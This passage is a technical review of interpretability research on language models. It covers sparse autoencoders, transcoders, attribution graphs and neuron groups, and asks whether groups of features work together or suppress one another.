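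Hindupur and colleagues tested both weaknesses on artificial clusters of points. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features identified a cluster perfectly when a flat boundary could separate it from the rest, but their F1 scores stayed below about 0.5 when no flat boundary could. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK reconstructed each cluster well only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. A single TopK dictionary will therefore tend to use too many features for a simple manifold or too few for a complex one.

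In the proposed SpaDE design, each feature has a location and fires when the activation is close to it. The number of features that fire can vary between inputs. SpaDE identified both kinds of cluster perfectly and had the most specific features in tests on a small language model trained on an artificial grammar and on the image model DINOv2.

SpaDE did less well on Llama, where Bhalla and colleagues found that it explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with more than 85% for the dictionaries in their main experiments. They also prove that a design based on locations cannot separate manifolds that add together. If an activation is the sum of a point for the day and a point for a colour, a feature located near that activation represents both the day and the colour, much like the "blue square" feature that Leask and colleagues describe. This problem did not arise for Hindupur and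 colleagues because they tested only concepts that exclude one another.

Another option, used in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, is to keep the sum of directions but make each dictionary unit a group of directions. Each unit then has several numbers instead of an ordinary feature's single firing strength, so one unit could in principle represent a whole circle.

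## Do groups of features do a job in the model's computation?

Features that fire together don't necessarily contribute to the same computation. In a sentence about Dallas, features for the city, for Texas and for newspaper prose may all be active, but only some of them will help the model name the capital of Texas. The evidence for most groups of dictionary features comes only from the features' directions or from records of when they fire. The circles for days and months are an exception, because Engels and colleagues moved activations around them and changed the model's answers.

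Grouping units by how often they fire together can put units with opposite effects in the same group and miss units that work together. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) often found pairs of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that responded to the same words but pushed the output in opposite directions. They also found that, more than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction had fired on an earlier token, so two units can contribute to the same prediction without ever firing on the same token.

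### What would show that a group works together

One sign that a group of features does a job in the model's computation is that the same words activate its members and the members push the output the same way. Interventions give stronger evidence. A group is necessary for a prediction if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction stays the same when researchers remove everything else, or at least everything else in the same layers.

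Removing a group's features one at a time is a poor test of whether the model needs them, because each can look dispensable even when the group determines the answer. Suppose a model is choosing between two words. Three features each add 4 logits to the right word's lead, and everything else subtracts 4. The lead is 8, which gives the right word a probability of almost 100%. Removing any one feature lowers the probability only to 98%, but removing all three lowers it to 2%.

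A sufficiency test can also mislead if the other layers already determine the answer, because the prediction will then stay the same whichever features the researchers keep. They therefore have to show that the layers they are testing affect the prediction.

The weights alone give some evidence about causes and effects. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe each feature by two sets of scores, one for the tokens it reads and one for the tokens it writes:

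Reads token t: eᵢ · t

Writes token u: dᵢ · u

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction and dᵢ its decoder direction, after a normalisation step. The vector t represents a token when it enters the model, and u is the vector the model uses to score a token as output. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features read a coherent set of tokens. The share of features that write a coherent set of tokens rises from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. In Gemma 2, that share averages about a quarter across layers. These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspection.

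A test of the writing scores set single features to zero and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. In 88% to 100% of pairs, the change was larger than for a comparison feature that fired at the same position in the same layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 logits, depending on the layer, against at most 0.13 for the comparison features. The test was fairly easy, because the comparison feature's weights did not link it to that token, but it shows that weights predict some direct effects. Many features don't read or write a clear set of tokens, and what they do depends on later layers. To find out what those features do, researchers have to trace the computation on a particular prompt.

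### Tracing a two-step question

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs for this purpose in 2025. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likeliest next tokens, and the edges show how much each node contributes to later ones. In the usual version, a transcoder's features stand in for the model's MLPs, and the attention patterns stay fixed. A feature's contribution to an output score y is approximately

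fᵢ × ∂y/∂fᵢ

If a feature fires at strength 3 and each extra unit of strength would add 0.5 to the score for "Austin", the feature contributes 1.5. This result applies to one prompt, because both the strength and the effect per unit change with the text.

The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin", a model can first identify the state and then recall its capital. The graphs support this account. "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which promote "Austin", while "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general.

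Even after pruning, the graph for Gemma 2 2B contains 1,182 features, which is too many to show this at a glance. Researchers so combine features that seem to play the same role into supernodes, with names such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours. A public hand-made version of the Dallas graph groups just 21 features into five supernodes, and about 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output flows through them.

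A supernode of this kind is specific to one prompt. Birardi and Paulo (2026) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that Lindsey and colleagues kept some features in a supernode that had several meanings, because one of those meanings fitted the prompt. In another text, the same features might belong to different supernodes. Hand-made supernodes also depend on the annotator's judgement, and several teams have tried to automate the grouping.

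### Automatic groups, tested by intervention

Arora and colleagues give each unit an attribution profile. For each prompt, the profile lists how much every earlier token contributed to the unit's activation, and how much the unit contributed to the scores of the five likeliest next tokens. The method could use dictionary features, but the experiments used neurons. The similarity of two neurons on a prompt is

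s = 2ac / (a + c)

where a is the cosine between their input lists and c the cosine between their output lists, with negative values set to zero. If a is 0.9 and c is 0.1, the score is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Neurons with the same causes but opposite effects score zero. Spectral clustering then forms the groups from scores averaged over prompts.

With 64 groups for a set of questions about state capitals, no pair within a group had completely opposed effects, compared with about 10% of pairs under k-means. The score was designed to exclude such pairs, so this mainly shows that the algorithm works as intended. The groups were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was 0.19, where 1 means compact, distant clusters and 0 means that members lie on the boundary between clusters.

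The interventions are more convincing. On the Dallas question, Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues set a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero, this fell to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. When they removed a group associated with the names of capitals, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Each removal caused a different mistake that fits the group's label. Removing most other groups one at a time had little effect on the top answers, either because those groups do little or because others can replace them.

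They also studied a prompt in which a hurried user mentions five leftover pills. Llama gave harmful medical advice in 28% of its replies. Zeroing a group of 13 neurons that responds to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. Doubling the group's activity lowered the share of harmful replies to 20%. Across 150 variants of the prompt, harmful advice was less common where the group contributed more (correlation −0.70), so the group seems to matter for more than one wording.

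The main weakness of these results is the lack of random groups for comparison. Birardi and Paulo made this comparison on four kinds of two-step question, and on three of them random sets of features suppressed the original answer more than the chosen groups did. Disrupting a prediction is easy, so they used the harder test of replacing one answer with another.

The groups come from Gemma 2 2B and a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and can write to several later ones. A language model writes four or five probe prompts about the concepts in the question, and fixed rules sort the features into groups by where they fire in those prompts. One feature fired on "is" in the Dallas question and looked like a detector for that word. In the probes it fired on "is", "the" and "as", always shortly before "capital", so the rules placed it in a group called "say capital". For the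 Dallas question, the method put 458 features into eight groups, which carry 53% of the influence from prompt to output.

To swap Indiana for Minnesota, for example, they subtracted the features in Indiana's groups and amplified those in Minnesota's. The table shows how often the model then gave the new answer.

| Question | Pairs tested | New answer, chosen groups | New answer, random features |
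|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the chosen groups. In a smaller test with Texas as the target, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states and the hand-made groups for 38. A set of about 100 features chosen only for their influence on the output succeeded for six states. So the groups' advantage comes from which features they contain, not just from intervening on influential features.

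The success rates are upper estimates because, for each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and answer groups, searched for an effective strength and counted the best result, though they did the same for the random sets. Some combinations also amplify features that directly promote the new answer, such as "say Austin", which would be expected to change the output whether or not the two-step account is right. Swapping only the state groups is a better test of that account, because the rest of the model still has to turn the new state into its capital.

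### When a sensible name is not enough

A language model can also form the groups directly. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini write a short description of each transcoder feature in a graph, based on texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. The model then proposed groups for the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest and revised the result. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

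They tested the method on 100 questions about the capitals of US states and other countries. In 97 of the graphs, it produced a group for the middle step, such as the state. Of the other three graphs, two contained relevant features that the method missed, and one contained none. Setting the middle group's activity to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling the activity raised that probability, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly.

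Patel and colleagues also measured how coherent the groups are. A language model read a summary of a group and tried to pick the one member of that group from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups about the size of typical hand-made ones, 67% for hand-made groups and 22% for random ones. The test slightly favors the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini sorted features by the same sort of description that the test uses, whereas people can also consider how features connect.

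A group can be coherent and easy to recognise, and so score well on this test, without revealing anything about how the model reaches its answer. Lindsey and colleagues had found that a model adds numbers along two routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. On about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of the 1,885 automatic groups had names that described any arithmetic mechanism. Most had names like "digit tokens" or "plus sign". Yet on a sample of these graphs, the language model picked the right member 87% of the time.

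The same method grouped 60% of transcoder features in the capital graphs but only 22% of neurons. This suggests that neurons are harder to describe, but the percentages exaggerate the difference. Patel and colleagues included about 148 neurons per graph and only 45 transcoder features so that the numbers grouped would be similar, and the method grouped 32 neurons and 27 features. Some useful concepts still had no neuron group. For a question about Burlington, the transcoder features included a group for Vermont, but the neurons did not.

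In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) group features without using descriptions. They represent each feature by the activations on which it fires most strongly, weighted by firing strength. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set into the other. Suppose, in one dimension, that one feature fires equally at 0 and 4, and another only at 2. Their averages are the same, but all the weight has to move by 2, so the distance is 2. To compare features from different layers, the method combines the activations of all the layers at each token.

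They tested the groups by asking a language model to separate members from outsiders. On graphs with 200 features from Gemma 2 2B, it scored 0.64 on the new groups and 0.62 on groups based on distances between decoder directions. Guessing would score about 0.5, since there were equal numbers of members and outsiders. The new groups are thus slightly easier to recognise, but, as in the arithmetic test, this does not show that they do a job in a model's computation.

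The researchers then looked for features that repeatedly ended up in the same group across graphs for similar tasks, and called these sets "modular feature groups". In sequences that count upwards, one group detects an opening bracket. Another contains induction features, which recognise a repeated pattern and continue it, for example by firing on "03" after "02" has appeared.

These examples are plausible, but the repetition is weaker evidence than it seems. The distance between two features comes from a fixed sample of text and doesn't depend on the graph, so two close features tend to fall into the same group whenever both appear. Repetition therefore mostly shows that a task uses both. The paper supports these groups with examples of what their members detect. A better test would be to remove a group and see whether the model does worse on its task.

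### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

Shilov and colleagues carried out the strictest test so far of whether groups are reusable. Their units are the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, not dictionary features, so the results do not depend on how well a dictionary describes the model. For each of ten million prompts, they scored every neuron by

|h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation at the last token and p is the probability of the likeliest next token. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked neurons that repeatedly appeared together. The Leiden algorithm then divided the graph at six resolutions. They excluded the last two layers and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

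They then tested the groups on another ten million prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the model's predictions before and after an intervention:

D = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities of token w before and after. If the model was originally certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability fell to 82%, and 0.7 means that it fell to about 50%. A group had to pass all three tests in the table on the same prompt and within the same set of layers. The last column gives the results for a group of six neurons that promotes words starting with a vowel after "an".

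| Test | Neurons removed from the chosen layers | Divergence required | Median for the "an" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group necessity | The group | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| Layer necessity | All except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |

The "always on" neurons are the 17 that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of prompts. Four of them are in the six layers that contain the "an" group. Those layers have 86,016 neurons, and keeping only ten of them was usually enough to preserve the prediction. Removing six random neurons changed very little, but removing the whole group had a larger effect than removing almost all the neurons in those layers, probably because the remaining neurons pushed the prediction towards words that don't fit after "an". For example, after "Diagnostic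 services play an", the top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial".

The figures in the table come from 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which Shilov and colleagues sampled without checking whether the group mattered on them. They also found that, of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed all the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". The group is therefore both reliable and specific, which is much better evidence that it does a job than a sensible label would be.

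Next, they tried keeping each possible subset of the six neurons on 100 prompts. The mean divergence was 0.06 with all six and 4.56 with none. Keeping only one neuron, in layer 14, brought it down to 0.68, but removing that neuron from the full group made almost no difference. Removing it along with two others raised the divergence to 2.20. The members can largely replace one another, like the three features in the earlier example. Other groups are less robust. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

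Most predictions do not have such a group. The 10.3% coverage on new prompts includes prompts on which a group accounts for only one layer. Coverage fell to 8.7% when Shilov and colleagues required a single group to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% when they required at least twelve. Under the one-layer requirement, groups of no more than 16 neurons were enough for 6.7% of prompts.

The loosest standard also helps explain why even shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts. A prompt counts as covered if any of thousands of groups passes in any of many sets of layers, so some prompts can count by chance. A group that passes accounts for only part of a prediction, because the attention layers and all the other neuron layers still work normally.

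A language model sorted 5,281 of the groups by apparent function. About 42% completed common phrases such as "each other", and another 20% suppressed a particular word. Grammar groups made up only 3% of the total but accounted for 15% of the prompts that any of these groups explained. Groups for topic vocabulary, such as football or abstract algebra, accounted for 3% of those prompts. Although the labels may be inaccurate, topic appears to describe very few of the predictions that small groups of neurons are known to control, whereas lobes differ mainly by topic.

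The method probably misses many groups. It considers only the last token, so it cannot find a mechanism that reads two numbers at earlier positions and adds them later. It also finds common behaviours more easily than rare ones. The true share of predictions that depend on small groups could therefore be higher than the 10.3% this search found.

### Transcoder features that are neurons in disguise

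Dictionary features overlap with neurons, even though researchers turned to dictionaries as an alternative to them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined the features of 13 open transcoders alongside the neurons of the models those transcoders imitate. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder is close to the direction that a single neuron reads and its decoder is close to the direction that the same neuron writes. Both cosines must be at least 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the transcoder.

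Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one transcoder. Many late-layer supernodes are therefore probably just groups of neurons.

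Neuron features also best match the model's own computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original MLP, which show how a small change in each input affects each output. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Using only neuron features gave about the same value, and using only the other features gave about 0.05. Some of this is true by definition, since a copy of a neuron reproduces that neuron's part of the Jacobian, so it is more informative that the other features add so little. Even 0.3 is a weak match, so a transcoder's fixed weights between features are an uncertain guide to how the model's parts affect one another.

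The same pattern appeared when they retrained transcoders with new random seeds. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, roughly 9,800 recurred, and about 7,600 of those were neuron features. In a dictionary of a million, only about 22,000 recurred, and just under half of those were neuron features. This could partly explain the instability that Paulo and Belrose found in autoencoders. Neurons are fixed parts of the model that can be recovered in every training run, whereas other features may depend more on where training starts.

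Both lines of work have studied addition. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out addition. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features for these neurons in three transcoders, and removing what those features contribute cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The scoring method of Shilov and colleagues, which did not use the list of 28, placed 17 of them among its top 40 neurons for addition in the same layer. This agreement is good evidence that the group is real. Automatic descriptions of transcoder features on a different model had revealed almost nothing like it.

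Transcoders have some advantages over neurons. They reconstruct the MLP's output more accurately and have features for specific two-word phrases. When the researchers looked for the best unit for each of 1,500 phrases, the transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the neuron's almost never did. In Gemma 3 4B, the colour red activated three neurons that also had other meanings, while some transcoder features combined neurons into a cleaner signal for red. It is uncertain whether the model uses such combinations. For now, a group of neuron features is easier to trust because researchers can test the same group directly in the model.

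### Do the members of a group interact?

The members of a module should also interact more with one another than with other features. The tests so far do not establish this, and it is often unlikely for supernodes, because features can have the same role without influencing each other.

A small graph shows how grouping features by interaction differs from grouping them by role. Suppose a model has two features for Dallas, two for Texas and two that promote "Austin", and each feature influences both features in the next step. A separate chain does the same for Oakland, California and Sacramento, so the graph has 16 edges. If each chain is a group, the modularity Q is 0.5. If each pair of features with the same role is a group, or supernode, Q is −0.19, because no edge connects two features with the same role. An algorithm that groups features by interaction would therefore find the two chains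 without separating their steps, while one that groups them by role would find the supernodes.

The neuron groups are closer to modules because each acts as a unit when removed. But a link in that graph shows only that two neurons matter on the same prompts. The six "an" neurons are in different layers and could influence one another, but they can also replace each other, which suggests that they contribute to the output largely in parallel. Shilov and colleagues expect that some groups carry out successive steps and others repeat the same contribution, but they have not yet determined which groups do which.

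A direct test needs a graph of how strongly units affect one another. Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to make such graphs easier to read in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024). Their method chooses directions in each layer based on how those directions affect the next layer, aiming for each to interact with only a few others. It produced sparser interactions than principal component analysis in small networks trained on modular addition and image classification. It brought no substantial improvement in language models, so it did not produce a clear graph to search for modules in them.

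Researchers now have the tools to try again. They could average the edges of attribution graphs over many prompts, search for densely connected groups, and compare their modularity with that of random graphs. They could then run the same three removal tests that were used on the neuron groups. Using neurons, or features that match them, would reduce the risk of finding modules that exist only in the transcoder.

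## Do groups of features compete with one another?

Groups of features might oppose each other, like the pairs of neurons with opposite effects that Arora and colleagues found. Several papers describe features as competing, but they use "competition" for four different things, only two of which are facts about the language model.

Two features may never fire together because hardly any text contains both concepts. *Sparse but Wrong* gives the example of Harry Potter and French poetry. Two features may also exclude each other because the autoencoder lets only a few features fire at once. Neither case requires any opposition in the model. The model's own weights can create opposition in two ways. One group can suppress another, making it fire less. Or both groups can fire freely while one makes an output more likely and the other makes it less likely.

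| Source of the opposition | On a text with both concepts | When more features can fire | When one group is forced on in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts rarely mix the concepts | Both groups fire | No change | The other group's input does not fall |
| The autoencoder lets few features fire | One group may be silent | Both groups fire | The other group's input does not fall |
| One group suppresses the other | One group is silent or weak | No change | The other group's input falls |
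| The groups push the output in opposite directions | Both groups fire | No change | The other group's preferred output loses support |

### Measuring the right thing

Forcing a group on is the most informative of these tests and the easiest to misread. A feature that isn't firing has a firing strength of zero whether another group is suppressing it or it has no support. The two cases can be told apart only by the feature's input, the number the encoder computes before applying ReLU. Suppose that number is −3. If another group contributes −4, removing that group would raise the input to 1 and the feature would fire. If the −3 is the feature's own offset, nothing is suppressing it.

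The measurement also has to come from a later layer, because two lobes or two families from the same layer could suppress each other only through their effects on later layers. The encoder computes all of a layer's features from the same activation, so none of them can influence another at that layer through the model's weights. Adding one feature's decoder direction does change the scores of features that overlap with it, but this happens inside the autoencoder.

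Output probabilities are also misleading, because they must add up to 1. Suppose only three words are possible, with logits of 3, 2 and 0. The second word has a probability of 26%. If a group of features raises the first word's logit to 5, the second word's probability drops to 5%, although its own logit hasn't changed. It is still 7.4 times as likely as the third word. A group opposes the second word only if it lowers that ratio.

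### Opposed directions are weak evidence

An autoencoder can make two features look like rivals by giving them opposed decoder directions. *Sparse but Wrong* reports that when too few features can fire, each feature picks up a negative amount of every concept that tends not to appear with its own. A feature for French poetry could then contain some of the Harry Potter direction in reverse. Forcing it on would make Harry Potter less likely in the output, even if the model's own representations of the two are unrelated. A dictionary with a better sparsity setting would not show this effect.

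Opposed directions also have no effect on the reconstruction unless the features fire together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure this with

I = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × E[fᵢfⱼ]

where the second factor is the average product of the two firing strengths. If two features have a cosine of −0.5 but never fire together, I is zero. A negative value means that the two contributions partly cancel in the reconstruction. As Costa and Tolooshams point out, this does not by itself imply any effect on the model's behaviour.

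### Exclusion inside the autoencoder

Under the TopK rule, whether a feature fires depends on the scores of all the others. If three features have scores of 2, 1.5 and 1.2, and k is 2, the third doesn't fire, although it would under ReLU. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Raising k to 3 makes the third feature fire without changing anything in the language model. A ReLU dictionary doesn't rank features, but its sparsity penalty still makes them compete during training because, as Bereska and colleagues note, each feature's activation has to improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty.

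Some autoencoders calculate firing strengths over several rounds, in which active features lower the scores of similar ones. Statisticians call this principle explaining away. Wet grass could mean rain or a sprinkler, but a wet roof points to rain and makes the sprinkler less likely. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that removing these interactions made it harder to recover the true features when their directions overlapped. This suppression can improve a dictionary, but it happens in the autoencoder rather than in the model being studied.

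In *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026) simulated the responses of the eye's three types of cone to more than 225 million pixels from 503 images. They then learned a dictionary of six directions, which corresponded to red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. Red and green almost never fired together, and neither did blue and yellow or black and white, even though nobody had built these pairs into the dictionary.

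The score of each feature is

uᵢ = aᵢ · x − Σ(aᵢ · aⱼ)sⱼ

where x is the colour, aᵢ the feature's direction and sⱼ the strength of each other feature. A feature fires only if its score exceeds a threshold. Similar directions therefore suppress each other, but opposed directions have a negative product and so *raise* each other's scores. Suppose red and green are 150 degrees apart and the threshold is 0.1. For a pure red of length 1, red fires at 0.9 and raises green's score from −0.87 to −0.09. Green still stays silent. The two exclude each other even though their direct interaction is excitatory, because using both would be a wasteful way to describe a colour.

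The exclusion also depends on the rest of the dictionary. If yellow lies halfway between red and green, one unit of yellow describes a pure yellow. Without a yellow feature, red and green would both fire, at a strength of 1.93 each. Belsten and colleagues found that the exclusive pairs changed with the number of features. There were none with four features, only black and white excluded each other with five, and white excluded both black and brown with seven. When they replaced the calculation with a simple projection onto the same six directions, red and green responded together to some colours, as did blue and yellow.

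If the brain performs a similar calculation, the exclusion could be a real property of vision. But a language model does not run the autoencoder that researchers train on it, so the same pattern in a dictionary is not evidence that features suppress one another in the model. The negative Ising couplings that Bhalla and colleagues found have the same limitation.

### Correlation mistaken for rivalry

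*Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) treats negative correlation between features as competition itself. The study compared 200 factual questions on which Gemma 2 2B's answers varied widely with 200 on which they were consistent. Negative correlations were stronger for the questions with varied answers at two of the 13 layers tested. This may be because the two sets of questions covered different mixes of subjects, since the dataset includes many types of people and things.

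Harshavardhan also took 20 negatively correlated feature pairs from layer 10 and pushed the activation along the difference between each pair's decoder directions. This changed the output on 20% of prompts, compared with 14% for random directions. The effect is small, and any change in the answer counted, even if it was unrelated to either feature. Random directions are also a weak baseline, and the difference between two uncorrelated features would have been a better one. Most importantly, the experiment did not measure whether strengthening one feature weakened the other. Both features were in the same layer, so any suppression would have had to appear later in the model.

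### The default refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) provides much better evidence of suppression, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The attribution graph suggests that this kind of refusal is the default. Features that fire in any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names activate them further.

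When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features. These had negative connections to the "can't answer" group, which was weakly active or inactive, and the model answered "Basketball".

The interventions mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified".

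The same groups may explain why the model, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named one he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar. Strongly inhibiting them raised the activity of the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features and eventually made the model refuse. The study of feature rivalry lacked this kind of test, in which researchers change one group and measure the other.

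Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. Interesting effects also required interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The suppression runs in one direction, from familiar names to the refusal, and no experiment showed the "can't answer" features suppressing the "known answer" group.

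### Dogs, cats and white stop signs

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced suppression between features in FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. One feature fired on the word "dog" and had negative connections to features for cats. To test whether this feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs, they multiplied the activity of chosen features by a negative number, which reverses their effects.

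| Prompt | Features reversed | Multiplier | Result in 36 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features | −60 | The cat disappeared in 32 |
| Dog | The suppressor | −60 | No cat appeared |
| Dog | Dog features | −60 | The dog disappeared in 29, and a cat appeared in 1 |
| Dog | Dog features and the suppressor | −20 and −30 | A cat replaced the dog in 13 |

Removing the dog was not enough to produce a cat, which fits the idea that something else was holding the cat features down. But multiplying the suppressor by −30 makes its negative connections positive, so it pushes the cat features up much harder than it normally holds them down. Setting the suppressor to zero would only switch it off, which would show whether releasing the cat features is enough. As Mazur and colleagues acknowledge, the last test also used a different strength for the dog features, so it does not isolate the suppressor's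 contribution.

The same paper gives an example of groups that have opposite effects on a later feature without having to suppress each other. Given the prompt "a white stop sign", FLUX.1 often draws a red one. Features that link stop signs with red increase the input to a later feature for red areas, while features for "white" reduce it. Across eight such prompts, the requested colour appeared in 36% of images. Reversing the red feature alone raised this to 56%, and also reversing three of the associated features raised it to 82%. Choosing the three extra features by how often they fired with the red one worked almost as well, at 77%. The clearer benefit of using the graph was that the object disappeared less often, in 14% of images instead of 22%.

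Two groups of features can have opposite effects on the output without supporting different answers. Some late features in Claude 3.5 Haiku fire just before a likely word, such as "Austin", and make that word less likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence. If so, they work with the features that promote "Austin".

The word "inhibitory" can also be misleading. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) removed 120 features from Geneformer, one at a time, and found 52,116 effects on later features. It describes 80% of these effects as inhibitory because removing the earlier feature lowered the later one, but that is what happens when the earlier feature supports the later one. Any suppression would be among the other 20%.

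### Recalled facts against stated facts

Earlier work on competition studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. GPT-2 small copied the answer from the prompt in 96% of 10,000 cases.

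Two heads accounted for about 70% of the opposition to the stated answer. They read "Google" from the prompt and made it less likely, rather than promoting "Apple". Removing both reduced the share of recalled answers from 4.1% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the stated word by five raised the share to about 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised it from 30% to about 50%.

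*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur et al., 2025) reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and Pythia. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most effective intervention on the strongest heads raised the share of recalled answers only from 15% to 22%. The method may miss the relevant heads in that model, or the mechanism may be spread over more heads. The effect also depended on the prompt's subject. Many of the original prompts were about products whose names contain the answer, such as Microsoft Office, and the same GPT-2 heads mattered much less for most other subjects.

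Dotsinski and colleagues also turned the second sentence into a question, and GPT-2 then gave the recalled answer half the time without any intervention. Strengthening the two heads on these prompts almost eliminated the stated answer, but about a third of the prompts produced a word that was neither answer. This suggests that the two heads oppose copying in general rather than specifically helping the model recall the fact. They compete with the heads that copy the stated word, so describing the two sides as "recall against copying" is misleading.

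### What would count as a competing component?

A group of features should meet three conditions before researchers call it a competing component. First, retraining the dictionary with a new random seed or a different size should produce a group that fires on the same inputs and has the same effects. Second, the group's members should act as a unit when researchers intervene on them. Third, the opposition should come from the model's weights, meaning that forcing the group on, at a strength it reaches in ordinary text, lowers the other group's input or the odds of that group's preferred output by more than forcing on a random group does.

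The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because removing a group and keeping only that group can lead to different conclusions. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) looked for the connections that make a language model sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user). Removing 9,776 of them reduced a sycophancy score from 82 to 20, but keeping only those connections produced a score of only 27. Preserving most of the behaviour took about 100,000 connections. Sycophantic and ordinary answers may well compete, but the pathway that produces sycophancy is not a small component.

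A group can also be enough to produce an answer without including the parts that suppress other answers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which divides a model's weights into small parts instead of using dictionary features, found that six parts were enough to give "her" a probability of about 90% in "The princess lost her crown", but these parts did not suppress the pathways that favour other words. Under a stricter test, the graph for "her" was much larger, and the graph for "his" in the matching sentence about a prince had 160 parts. Researchers who look for the smallest sufficient group may therefore discard the parts that suppress competing answers.

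### Which groups qualify?

On present evidence, lobes do not meet any of the conditions. Li and colleagues chose the number of lobes and did not intervene on the lobes. Code and dialogue lobes would be active in different blocks of text even if neither affected the other. Artificially activating thousands of code features would probably make code more likely and conversation less likely, but conversation could become less likely only because probabilities add up to 1.

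Child features in the same family often exclude each other, but some dictionaries, such as the one by Muchane and colleagues, enforce this by design. Absorption can look even more like suppression, because the child's concept does lower the parent's score. But the negative weight that lowers it is part of the autoencoder, and a dictionary trained differently might not have it.

Features that split from the same feature in a smaller dictionary are an even weaker example of competition. The base64 features for letters and digits differ mainly in whether a digit is likely to come next, and they could push the output in opposite directions on that point. But a larger dictionary would split both features again, so the boundary between them depends partly on the dictionary's size.

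Manifold groups provide a better argument for exclusion in the model itself. Engels and colleagues changed the model's answers by moving activations around the circle of days. An activation can be at only one point on the circle, so moving it towards Monday takes it away from Friday. This exclusion does not depend on how a dictionary divides the circle, but it is between values of one quantity within a single group. Competition between groups would mean, for example, that the circle for days suppressed the one for months, which the experiments did not test.

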